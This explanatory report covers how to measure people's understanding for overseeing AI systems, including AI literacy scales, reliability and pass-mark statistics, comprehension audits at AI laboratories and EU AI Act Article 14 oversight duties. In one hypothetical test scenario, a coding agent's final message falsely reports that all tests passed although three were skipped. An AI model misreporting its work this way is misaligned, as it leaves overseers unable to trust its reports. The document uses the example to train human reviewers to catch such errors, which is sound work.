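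The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan before giving their final judgement, another considered what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback on the work. The researchers counted feedback as accurate if it identified the error in a faulty plan or found no error in a sound one.

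Participants also completed a 13-statement scale of open-minded thinking and a six-statement scale of need for cognition. According to the paper, more open-minded people were less accurate, with an odds ratio of 0.72 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.86) for each unit on the scale. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a person with a 52% chance of being accurate has odds of 52 ÷ 48, or about 1.08. Multiplying by 0.72 gives odds of 0.78, or a chance of about 44%. For need for cognition, the odds ratio was 1.21 (0.98 to 1.48), which would raise the same person's chance to about 57%, but this result could easily be due to luck.

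These odds ratios probably point the wrong way, because the statistical model they come from contradicts the simple averages in the same paper:

- On average, the group that identified assumptions was the most accurate, followed by the group that did both exercises, the group that did neither and the what-if group. The model puts them in exactly the opposite order, with estimated accuracies of 33%, 42%, 52% and 58%.
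- On average, people were less accurate on the faulty plans than on the sound ones. In the model, they were more accurate on the faulty ones. Everyone did all five tasks, so adjusting for differences between people can hardly explain this.
- The paper describes people who changed their rating of the AI's work as less likely to make mistakes, but the odds ratio it gives for them is 0.66. If the model predicted accuracy, that figure would mean they were less accurate.

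All three contradictions would disappear if the model had predicted mistakes instead of accurate judgements. The estimated accuracies would then be 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, in the same order as the averages. The odds of an accurate judgement would be about 1.39 times as high (1 ÷ 0.72) for each extra unit of open-minded thinking. People with a higher need for cognition would be slightly less accurate, if there was any difference. The paper doesn't mention a reversal, so someone would have to check the data and code to confirm one.

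A separate model in the paper does fit the averages. In that model, more open-minded people were less likely to change their rating of the AI's work after the exercises (odds ratio 0.60). Even people who are willing to change their minds would have had less reason to if their first judgement was good.

Until someone settles the direction, an employer shouldn't use these scales to select reviewers. Even then, job applicants could exaggerate, as they could on Lau and colleagues' scale.

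### Knowledge of AI

Tests of AI literacy come closer to a reviewer's work. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 22 studies that validated 16 scales. Thirteen relied on self-ratings, and only three scored answers as right or wrong. Most scales had good evidence about which questions go together and how consistently people answer them. Few had good evidence that they covered the right content, and nobody had estimated their measurement error. Separate studies had rechecked only three scales, all of them self-ratings. The oldest scale dated from 2021, so even the established instruments in this field have a short track record.

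The self-rating questionnaire that Koch and colleagues studied has people rate how well they can assess the advantages and disadvantages of using AI. In one question on the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS), the 51-question test whose scores were almost unrelated to such ratings, people instead look at a picture of a decision tree and say which category a blueberry would end up in.

Four tests with right and wrong answers are suitable for adults:

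| Test | Questions | Who took it | Reliability | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy test (AILIT) | 31 | 1,286 university students | Strong evidence, according to Lintner | Average 18.8 |
| AICOS | 51 | 514 German-speaking adults | 0.83 | – |
| AICOS-S (short form) | 12 | 2,131 German-speaking adults | 0.71 | Median 8 |
| Klein-Avraham and colleagues' test | 26 | 800 adults in Israel | – | – |

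AILIT has 30 multiple-choice questions with four options each, plus one sorting question. The content ranges from recognising everyday uses of AI to distinguishing two ways of training a system. Someone who guessed on every multiple-choice question would get 7.5 right on average. Scores had a standard deviation of 5.6, so roughly two-thirds of students probably scored between 13 and 24. Lintner thinks the test could also suit professionals who use AI, but the validation evidence comes from students. *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)* (Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a shorter version, also for university students.

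AICOS covers six topics: applying AI, creating it, detecting it, its ethics, generative AI, and understanding how AI works. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduced the test, suggests that it could have a modular structure. A tester might then give people only the part on generative AI, for example. But a short part of a test is much less reliable than the whole. If r is the reliability of the full test and k is the fraction of the questions that remain, the expected reliability is:

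$r_{\text{part}} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k - 1)\,r}$

AICOS-S has two questions on each of six topics, so the expected reliability of a score on one topic is (0.167 × 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.833 × 0.71), or about 0.29. For a sixth of the full AICOS, the same calculation gives about 0.45. The formula assumes that questions on the same topic are no more closely related than questions on different topics, so the real figures could be higher. Still, a reviewer who gets both ethics questions wrong on AICOS-S may have been unlucky, so her result isn't a good reason to send her on an ethics course.

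The Klein-Avraham test is unusual because it covers how to judge what AI produces as well as facts about AI. Verí reports that people who scored higher on the part about judging AI output tended to trust generative AI less.

Scores on these tests can show whether a group of reviewers knows more about AI than a group of students, or whether a general AI course taught the reviewers anything, but not whether a reviewer understands the system she works with. The benefits reviewer could place the blueberry correctly without knowing that her system skips handwriting.

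### Workload and trust

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), published in 1988, measures how demanding a task felt. People rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. The benefits office could use it to learn whether staff find long files exhausting. But a low rating can mean that the summary was clear or that the reviewer stopped reading the file.

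Ghosh and colleagues measured workload with a version of NASA-TLX. The what-if group accepted faulty work significantly more often than the group that identified assumptions, but overall workload did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Someone who looked only at the workload ratings would not have known that the what-if group was missing more errors.

The Trust in Automation Scale has 12 statements, and its short form, S-TIAS, has three. According to Verí, people's scores on both changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and S-TIAS predicted whether people intended to rely on a system. However, high trust is only appropriate if the system is good. If an update makes the summaries less accurate, the office should want its reviewers' trust scores to fall.

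*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) lists two different questionnaires with this name, one from 2000 and one from 2019, so researchers should also say which one they used.

### Situation awareness

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s, measures whether people know what is going on during a task. The tester pauses a simulation at random moments, hides the screens and asks the person what they have noticed, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

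SAGAT is an established procedure, but testers have to write new questions for each job. To test a developer who supervises a coding agent, they might ask her which files the agent has changed, whether those changes fit the plan she approved, and what the agent will probably do next. A good score shows that she was following events when the simulation stopped, but not that she would have stepped in if something had gone wrong.

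The method is less suitable for the benefits reviewer. The summary is finished before she sees it and she can look back at the file whenever she likes, so hiding the screen would mostly test her memory.

### Understanding of input features

Many explanations of AI decisions mention the information the AI used. If a bank's system rejects a loan because of the applicant's "low character", the explanation won't help anyone who doesn't know what the bank means by character. *The feature understandability scale for human-centred explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents two questionnaires for identifying such problems. One has eight statements and covers numerical features, such as a person's debt. The other has nine and covers categorical features, such as the type of loan. People rate each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

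The researchers interviewed six experts, held two small focus groups and ran a pilot with 89 people. They then collected ratings online for nine features from medicine, lending and hiring. A designer could use the questionnaires to find out which features people consider clear before building explanations around them.

Rossberg and colleagues define understanding a concept as being able to explain it to someone else, but their scale measures self-rated understanding. A benefits reviewer might rate "household income" as perfectly clear while wrongly believing it includes the wage of a son who has moved out.

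### The case for established instruments

When an established instrument measures the right thing, using it saves the tester a great deal of work, because other researchers have already checked which questions go together and how consistently people answer them. With a new test, the tester would have to check this, and might learn only after testing everyone that half the questions don't work.

Some established instruments also have norms, which are scores from a large group for comparison. If a reviewer gets 8 out of 12 on the office's own test, the office can't tell whether that is unusual until many other people have taken it. On AICOS-S, 8 is the median among German-speaking adults, a score of 4 marks roughly the lowest 15%, and 11 marks roughly the highest 15%. These norms show how much a reviewer knows compared with other people, but not how much a reviewer needs to know.

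Shared instruments also make it possible to compare studies. Kim and colleagues reviewed 73 papers in which people evaluated explanations of AI systems. Explanations helped in some studies, didn't help in others, and in still others helped only certain people or only on certain measures. If each study uses its own measure, readers can't tell whether the explanations or the measures caused the disagreement.

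Only 19 of the 73 papers (26%) used an evaluation framework that also appeared in another paper in the sample. The other 54 used their own questions or adapted them from a study that appeared only once. Some of those 54 may still have used an established instrument, because a well-known scale wouldn't count if only one paper in the sample used it. The nine shared frameworks covered things like trust, workload, satisfaction and ease of use, and none was a test with right and wrong answers. Researchers can therefore choose from several existing questionnaires to measure trust, but they will often have to write their own questions to test understanding.

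Finally, an established instrument gives researchers less freedom to choose questions that favour their own product. Suppose a company writes 20 questions to test its explanations and finds that the explanations made no difference to reviewers' scores. It could then drop some questions and recalculate the scores until a difference appeared. Each attempt would be another chance of a false positive, as with Hase and Bansal's many comparisons. Researchers who use a published scale unchanged can't drop questions, but they could try several scales and report only the best result, so they should name the scale before collecting any data.

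### The case for writing a new test

These advantages don't matter if the instrument measures the wrong thing. No published test includes the £1,900 error or a question about what the office's system does with a handwritten note. Reviewers need to know about both, and the tester can only find out whether they do by asking them.

The gap is especially large for people who supervise AI agents. Verí sorted published measures into four areas: knowledge and use of AI, checking its claims, relying on it appropriately, and controlling agents. The last area includes skills such as:

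- giving an agent only the permissions it needs
- noticing when new evidence means that an approved plan is no longer right
- deciding whether to continue, go back to an earlier version or start again
- looking for evidence that the work is complete, rather than accepting the agent's message that it is

Verí found no validated instrument for individuals that covers the full set of these skills. Of the 20 instruments or instrument families on the map, 17 cover none of them, and one has a single statement about customising an agent. The other two cover some of the skills, but one measures how teams of people and agents behave in games, and the other is a workplace scenario from robotics training in the US Navy. In the Navy study, the scenario gave more information about people's practical skill with AI than general tests did.

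Verí decided alone which areas each instrument covers and didn't search every database, so the map may be missing a suitable test. But the result fits how new the job is. In interviews Verí cites, 17 experienced developers said they oversee agents by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. A test about image classifiers or decision trees has little to do with these tasks.

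Ghosh and colleagues also had to write some of their own questions, because no validated questionnaire covered how people experienced the exercises about AI plans.

### Adapting an established instrument

Researchers often try to get the benefits of both approaches by changing a published scale to suit their study. Kim and colleagues found four studies that used Hoffman's explanation satisfaction scale, and none is known to have used it in its original form. Two kept eight of the nine statements, one kept five, and one didn't list the statements it kept. People answered on a five-point scale in two of the studies and a seven-point scale in another. Readers therefore can't compare the scores directly, even though they all have the same name.

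The same thing happened to a questionnaire about trust in online shops, which several of the studies used for AI systems. One study used only one of the three original statements about good intentions and one of the four about competence. Even when researchers keep every statement, the old evidence may no longer apply, because trusting a shop to deliver a parcel may differ from trusting an AI system to be right.

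Dropping questions also makes it possible again to pick favourable ones. There are 126 ways to keep five statements out of nine. Scores from a shorter test are less reliable too. If the office cut AICOS-S from 12 questions to six to save time, its reliability would fall from 0.71 to about 0.55, according to the formula above, and the norms would no longer apply.

Some changes do less harm. Ghosh and colleagues left physical demand out of NASA-TLX, because writing takes little physical effort, and used a five-point scale. They could still compare their four groups with each other, because everyone answered the same questions, but they couldn't compare their averages with those from studies that used the original.

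The new evidence an adapted instrument needs depends on what was changed. After replacing "shop" with "AI system" in a questionnaire, the tester should interview a few people about what they think the statements mean, then check whether the statements group together as they did before. After shortening a test, she should estimate its reliability again and see how closely its scores match those from the full version. For a translation, she also has to check that the questions are equally hard in both languages. If she can't collect this evidence, she should use the original or describe her version as a new test.

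### Choosing between them

An employer or researcher can decide in five steps:

1. **Write down the claim.** "We want to measure AI skills" is too vague. "Reviewers who pass can find outdated facts in summaries of benefit claims" is specific enough to test.
2. **Look for an instrument that measures exactly that.** Read the questions, because the title may be misleading. If the claim is about what people can do, a questionnaire about how confident they feel won't support it.
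3. **Check whether it suits the people taking it.** An instrument validated on students may be too easy for software developers. The language matters too. When Lintner reviewed AILIT, nobody had revalidated its English version, and the norms for AICOS-S come from German speakers.
4. **Check its age and whether people can find the answers.** Lintner warns that some AILIT questions about typical uses of AI may become out of date. *Items in the AICOS Long Version*, a document on the University of Würzburg's website, gives the questions in German and English along with the right answers. That helps researchers who want to examine the test. But a job applicant could also find it, so an employer shouldn't use those questions to decide whom to hire.
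5. **Use the instrument unchanged if it passes these checks.** If it needs changes, collect new evidence for the adapted version. If nothing suitable exists, write a bespoke test, starting with an analysis of the job.

Suppose the benefits office is choosing between two screen layouts and wants to know which one reviewers find less demanding. NASA-TLX already measures how demanding work feels, so the office can assign reviewers to the layouts at random and compare their ratings. Developing a new questionnaire would take longer, and it would probably work less well. If the office also wants to claim that the better layout helps people catch errors, it has to plant errors and count how many reviewers find with each layout.

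Next, the office wants to decide which recruits can check summaries without supervision. It needs its own test with real files, and it should check whether scores on that test predict how many seeded errors recruits find later. AICOS-S is short and has norms, but it measures general AI knowledge. A recruit could score 11 out of 12 without ever having seen a benefits file, and an excellent housing officer might score 5. The office needs a test of general AI knowledge only if it can show that such knowledge helps people do the job.

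A software company may need both kinds of test. Suppose it wants to know whether its course on supervising coding agents works, and whether the course works only for people who already know a lot about AI. It could give 100 developers an established AI knowledge test such as GLAT, then send a random half on the course. GLAT was validated on students, so the company should first try it on a few developers. If nearly all of them get full marks, the test can't distinguish those who know a lot from those who know less.

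After the course, all 100 developers would review recordings of agents at work in which the company has planted problems. In one recording, the agent might report in its final message that all the tests passed, although three are marked as skipped in the log. The company would have to write this review task itself, because no published test covers it. It would then compare how many problems the two groups found and check whether the difference was larger among developers with high GLAT scores.

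The company should keep the two scores separate. If it added them together, a developer who knew a lot about AI could get a good total despite approving the code with the skipped tests.

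## How precise is a score, and where can a pass mark be set?

The benefits office has now written its 12-question test and plans to let recruits who pass it check summaries without supervision. One recruit scores 8, but she might have scored 9 with a better night's sleep or a luckier choice of files. If the pass mark is 9, she can't work alone because of that one point. The office needs to know how much scores vary by chance and how many people it will misjudge at each possible pass mark.

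### Agreement between questions

Testers often estimate reliability from a single sitting, by checking whether people who do well on some questions also do well on the others. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$

Here $k$ is the number of questions, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the scores on question $i$, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the total scores. (Variance is the standard deviation squared.) If answers to different questions were unrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the question variances, and alpha would be zero. When the same people tend to get many questions right, the totals spread out more and alpha rises.

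Suppose the office's total scores have a standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4) and the variances of the 12 questions add up to 1.4. Alpha is then 12/11 × (1 − 1.4/4), or about 0.71.

Alpha assumes that every question reflects understanding equally strongly. If some reflect it more than others, alpha comes out slightly too low. Omega drops this assumption. The tester runs a factor analysis, which gives each question a loading, $\lambda_i$, for how strongly it reflects the shared ability, and a leftover variance, $u_i$:

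$\omega = \frac{(\sum \lambda_i)^2}{(\sum \lambda_i)^2 + \sum u_i}$

Suppose a test has four questions, each with a total variance of 1. Two questions have loadings of 0.8 and two have loadings of 0.4. The loadings add up to 2.4, and so do the leftover variances (1 minus each squared loading). Omega is 2.4² ÷ (2.4² + 2.4) = 5.76 ÷ 8.16, or about 0.71, while alpha is 0.68.

Both statistics can also be too high. If four questions use the same file, a recruit who misreads one letter may lose all four marks, and that one mistake makes her answers look consistent. Neither statistic can detect that someone was tired all afternoon, because tiredness affects every question. To measure that effect, the office has to test people on two different days.

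### Agreement between markers

Suppose two managers each mark the same 100 written explanations as adequate or inadequate. They both accept 70, both reject 10, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects, so they agree on 80%. Each manager accepts 80% of the explanations. If they had each accepted 80% at random, they would still have agreed 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond chance, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance:

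$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

The managers' kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38. If they had both accepted 40 and both rejected 40, they would also have agreed on 80%, but kappa would be 0.60. The office should look at both percentage agreement and kappa, because high agreement is easy to reach when nearly everyone passes. When grades have an order, such as pass, conditional pass and fail, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between pass and fail as worse than one between neighbouring grades.

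### Difficulty and discrimination

A total score treats all questions alike, although some are harder and some are better at separating people who understand from people who don't. Item response theory describes each question separately. In its two-parameter model, the chance that a person answers correctly is:

$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$

A person's level of understanding is θ, usually on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A question's difficulty, b, is the level at which someone has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply that chance rises with understanding around that level.

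Suppose the question about the son's wage has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5. A recruit one standard deviation below average has an 18% chance of getting it right, and one the same distance above has an 82% chance. For an equally difficult question with a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so the office learns much less from a right answer.

The model also gives the precision of a test at each level of understanding. If all 12 questions had a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, the standard error would be about 0.38 for an average recruit but 0.91 for a recruit two standard deviations above average, who would get nearly every question right. An office that only wants to know who passes should therefore choose questions whose difficulty is close to the pass mark.

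The office probably can't use the model yet. Estimating the two figures for every question usually takes several hundred test-takers, and the pilot had 30. The formula also puts a very weak recruit's chance of a correct answer near zero, which is wrong for a question with two options, so testers need a third parameter for guessing.

### The standard error of a score

The standard error of measurement turns reliability into points on the test:

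$\text{SEM} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$

For the office's test, the standard error of measurement is 2 × √0.29, or about 1.08 points. If a recruit could take many equivalent tests without learning from them, about 95% of her scores would fall within 2.1 points of her long-run average. A score of 8 is therefore compatible with a long-run average of roughly 6 to 10.

Comparing two people is harder still, because luck affects both scores. Their scores have to differ by about three points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the office shouldn't use the test to choose a recruit who scored 9 over one who scored 8.

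Reliability depends on who takes the test, but the standard error tends to stay about the same from group to group. If the office gave the test to experienced staff whose scores had a standard deviation of only 1.5, reliability would fall to about 0.48, even though each score would be just as precise. An employer should therefore ask a test's publisher for the standard error as well as the reliability.

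A longer test helps, but slowly. With 24 similar questions, the standard error would fall from 9% of the maximum score to about 6%.

### Where to put the pass mark

Norms such as those for AICOS-S can't supply a pass mark, so testers often ask experts to set one. In the Angoff method, named after the psychologist William Angoff, experts imagine a reviewer who is only just good enough to work alone. They estimate her chance of answering each question correctly, and the sum of the chances is the pass mark. Suppose the office's panel gives these average estimates:

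| What the questions test | Questions | Chance of a right answer | Expected marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts that a later document has changed | 4 | 0.70 | 2.80 |
| Noticing omissions | 3 | 0.65 | 1.95 |
| Predicting what the system will miss | 2 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Accepting sound summaries | 2 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| Choosing between correcting and sending back | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Total | 12 | | 8.85 |

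The office would round this to 9. But the five experts' own totals might be 7.9, 8.5, 8.8, 9.2 and 9.85. With so few experts and that much disagreement, another panel could easily have arrived at 8 or 10.

Experts also find the task difficult. An expert who has just read the answer key may forget how hard the question was, and each expert may picture a different "just good enough" reviewer. The panel should first agree on what such a reviewer can and can't do, then answer the questions without the key. After the experts make their first estimates, the office can show them how many people in the pilot got each question right and let them revise.

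The contrasting groups method starts from people instead of questions. Suppose several offices give the test to 200 candidates, then let all of them review for three months while colleagues recheck their work. Without knowing the scores, the offices judge 140 of the candidates competent and 60 not. They can then see what would have happened at each pass mark:

| Pass mark | Competent people who fail (of 140) | Others who pass (of 60) | Share of passes who are not competent |
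|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 30 | 19% |
| 9 | 21 | 15 | 11% |
| 10 | 45 | 6 | 6% |

A mark of 9 makes the fewest mistakes, at 36. If the offices think that wrongly passing someone does three times as much harm as wrongly failing someone, a mark of 10 does slightly less harm (45 wrongful failures + 3 × 6 wrongful passes = 63, compared with 66 for a mark of 9). If wrongful failures are three times as bad, because recruits are scarce or would lose their jobs, a mark of 8 is best. The data can't show which mistake is worse, so the managers have to decide and should record their reasons.

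The table depends on the judgements of who is competent. If colleagues missed the same errors as the candidates, some of the people judged competent are not. A mark that works best for one group will usually work a little less well for the next, so the offices should check it on new candidates.

### Who the test gets wrong

At a pass mark of 9, the test passes 85% of the competent candidates (119 people) and 25% of the others (15 people). It therefore reduces the share of people reviewing alone who are not competent from 30% to about 11% (15 of the 134 who pass). But it also fails 66 candidates, and 21 of them, almost a third, could have done the job.

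These shares change with the mix of candidates. If only 80 of the 200 had been competent, the same test would have passed 68 of them and 30 of the other 120. About 31% of those who passed would not have been competent, even though the test was no worse.

Retakes increase false passes. A recruit whose long-run average is 8 has about a 32% chance of scoring at least 9 on one attempt. If she can take three equivalent tests and count the best, her chance rises to about 69%, even if she learns nothing between them. The office should average the attempts, or limit retakes to people who have had more training.

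An organisation can also use two cut-offs instead of a single pass mark. Recruits who score 11 or 12 might start work, those who score 6 or less might return to training, and those in between might review real files for a month while a colleague checks their work. This costs more than using a single pass mark, but it provides more evidence about the people the test is most likely to misclassify.

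### Separate minimums or one total

With a pass mark of 9, a recruit can get all three questions about omissions wrong and still pass by getting everything else right. If missing an omission can lead to a family losing its housing, other strengths don't make up for that weakness. The office could require at least two right answers out of three on omissions and three out of four on outdated facts.

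Scores on such short parts are imprecise, though. A good reviewer with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly will meet the minimum for omissions about 90% of the time and for outdated facts about 82% of the time. She will meet both about 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of such reviewers would fail through bad luck. An office that wants separate minimums needs to ask more questions on each part or let reviewers retake a part they failed.

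Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, make a case for separate minimums. They worry that people who hand more and more reasoning to AI systems will keep approving outputs after they have lost the ability to check them. Their "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" is the least understanding a person in a given role needs for her oversight to mean anything. It has three parts:

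- **Verification:** finding unsupported steps and contradictions that fluent wording hides.
- **Reconstruction:** rebuilding the reasoning behind an output under time pressure.
- **Boundary awareness:** noticing when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and passing the case on.

Lin and colleagues say that strength in one part cannot offset failure in another. They suggest checks without AI help, such as diagnosing planted software bugs or reviewing medical charts with planted errors. If people can't meet the threshold, the organisation should redesign the work, narrow the person's role or give the responsibility to someone else.

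The main text claims that oversight often collapses abruptly below a certain level of understanding, but it gives no score for that threshold and reports no experiment to locate one. An employer could test the claim by plotting the share of seeded errors that reviewers find against their comprehension scores. If the share drops suddenly below some score, that score would be a natural pass mark. If the share declines steadily as scores fall, no score separates safe reviewers from unsafe ones, and the pass mark depends on how the employer weighs wrongly passing a reviewer against wrongly failing one.

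### Coaching, leaks, AI help and language

Even a carefully chosen pass mark can stop working when people prepare for the test. Coaching may teach recruits to understand files or only to recognise the kind of question the office tends to ask, and a rise in scores could come from either. Scores can also rise when coaching has no effect. If the average score is 9.5, recruits who scored 5 can expect to score about 6.3 on an equivalent test without coaching (9.5 − 0.71 × 4.5), because many of them were unlucky the first time. The office should coach a random half of the low scorers and compare the two halves, preferably on how well they catch errors seeded in real work.

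Leaked questions inflate scores more on a short test. Suppose a recruit's long-run average is 7, so she has about an 8% chance of reaching 9. If a friend tells her the answers to three of the 12 questions, she can expect those three marks plus about 5.25 from the rest, and her chance of passing rises to about 40%. To detect leaks, the office can keep several versions of the test and watch for questions that suddenly become easier while the others don't. New versions will differ in difficulty, so each should share some questions with an older one. Scores on the shared questions show whether the recruits or the test has changed.

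AI help during the test can also turn failures into passes. Some people in Shen and Tamkin's pilots used AI against instructions. If a quarter of the 60 candidates who weren't competent did the same, and everyone in that quarter passed, about 26 of the 60 would pass instead of 15, and around 18% of all the people who passed would not be competent.

Supervising the test prevents most of this, but banning all tools isn't always right. If reviewers use a second AI system at work to search the file, a test without it measures a different job. Lin and colleagues want people to show they can still reason when help is missing, late or in dispute, though they don't rule out all tools. The office could allow the search system for some questions and remove it for others, then set a minimum score for each part.

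Small disadvantages also matter near the pass mark. Suppose a non-native speaker understands the files well enough to average 9 in the long run, but difficult wording in the questions lowers her average to 8. Her chance of passing falls from about 68% to 32%. The office should check individual questions for unfair wording, give everyone enough time, and compare how often competent people fail in each language group.

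### Comprehension audits at AI laboratories

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposed making AI development depend on a test of understanding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues fear that researchers will approve work they don't understand, including changes to the systems that train the next AI model.

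An auditor from outside the team would choose a "contribution", such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the way a model learns. After studying it, the auditor would call the people responsible, at short notice, to an oral examination that might last up to 90 minutes. The team could use AI tools to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditor would ask follow-up questions to expose rehearsed answers, and would look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it, not just on the day of the examination.

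The depth of understanding required varies:

| Tier | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design of the contribution, how the software behaves, how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of the results |
| Limited | Inner workings of the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour |

The last row is there because nobody can yet fully explain why large AI models behave as they do. The team only has to know as much about this as the industry does.

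Each audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass means that less important parts have gaps, which the team must close by a deadline. A single critical gap means failure, however strong the other parts are. After a failure, the laboratory has to pause any release that depends on the contribution until the team has fixed the problem and an auditor has confirmed the fix. After repeated failures, the unit could lose permission to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. If the meeting isn't held in time, the contribution goes on hold.

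Teams can appeal to a review board, but restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, since the team could study before a new one. Bodkin and colleagues also want to protect staff from punishment or bad performance reviews after a failure.

Two invented cases illustrate the grading. In one, a team describes the design of its testing software well but wrongly says that the software leaves unfinished runs out of its rankings. The team fails because the code fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. In the other, an engineer repeats a test after an odd result, reports the second run and admits that he can't justify excluding the first. His team passes because the auditors treat this as poor scientific judgement rather than a lack of understanding. Other auditors might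 reasonably disagree, since knowing what a repeated run can prove is arguably part of understanding the analysis.

The team passes a question if any member can answer it. This is sensible for shared work, but it favours large teams. If each person independently has a 40% chance of knowing an answer, one person working alone can answer 40% of the questions, and a team of four can answer about 87%. Even when the team passes a question, the person who approves the next change may not have known the answer.

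Auditors should also make allowances for anxiety, disability and limited fluency, give people time to answer, and repeat answers back to check that they heard them as intended. This should mean that fewer non-native speakers are failed wrongly. But different auditors may make different allowances, and an auditor who is too helpful may improve an answer when repeating it back.

### What 17 audits can detect

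Auditors can't examine everything, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits would probably turn up at least one failure. If a share p of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one in n audits is:

$1 - (1 - p)^n$

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
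| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of contributions fail, the chance that 17 audits include at least one failure is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or just over 99%. This assumes that failures are independent, but one badly run team could produce several.

It also assumes that auditors never make mistakes. If they noticed only 60% of failures, 17 audits would have a 94% chance of finding a failure, and the laboratory would need 29 for a 99% chance. If every team understood its work but auditors wrongly failed 5% of teams, 17 audits would still produce at least one failure 58% of the time.

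Finding one failure in 17 also gives only a rough idea of how common failures are, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 29%. The result is a reason to look more closely, as Bodkin and colleagues intend, but it can't establish that a laboratory has lost track of its work.

### Whether the audits have been tested

Bodkin and colleagues do not report a trial of the audits, a measure of agreement between auditors, or any link between grades and later defects. They acknowledge the lack of real-world experience and call their grading rules immature.

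They studied code review in 2,135 public software repositories from AI developers, comparing early 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines was 46% of the early-2024 figure for changes with no detected AI use, and 36% of that same figure for changes with traceable AI use. Reviewers may be paying less attention, as the researchers suggest. But regular contributors were also submitting far more code, so comments per line could fall even if reviewers spent as long as before on each change. Comments also don't measure whether anyone understood the code.

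The researchers propose a three-month pilot at one laboratory, with at least 22 audits and no power to stop releases. Two auditors would grade each audit separately before comparing notes, with a target of 90% agreement on both the topic grades and the presence of minor gaps. That target may be too easy, because two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree about 90.5% of the time. Their kappa would be zero, so the pilot should report kappa as well.

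Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the pilot finds few gaps, they won't know whether staff understand their work or the audits miss gaps. A known-groups comparison would help. Auditors could examine some people who did the work and others who had only read an AI-written summary of it, without knowing which were which. If both groups passed equally often, the audits wouldn't be measuring understanding. To find out whether the grades predict later problems, the laboratory could have people who don't know the grades count the serious defects that come to light in each audited contribution over the following year.

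OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets no test and no pass mark for the people who oversee high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

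- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene, or stop the system safely

For certain biometric identification systems, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out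 that these dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't count on another delay. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply generally falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities don't get this exemption.

The amendment also relaxed the separate Article 4 duty on staff's knowledge of AI. Organisations must take measures to support that knowledge but no longer have to ensure a "sufficient level" in each person. As Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains, they will have to document their training but not certify anyone's competence. The duty to assign competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems remains.

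Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check whether an organisation meets Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether overseers have had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation could satisfy every item while its overseers miss most errors. Researchers could instead watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice faulty outputs and override them correctly. This provides much better evidence, but it needs expertise and money, the results may not apply in another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the study after the system or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a study when the answers are unclear.

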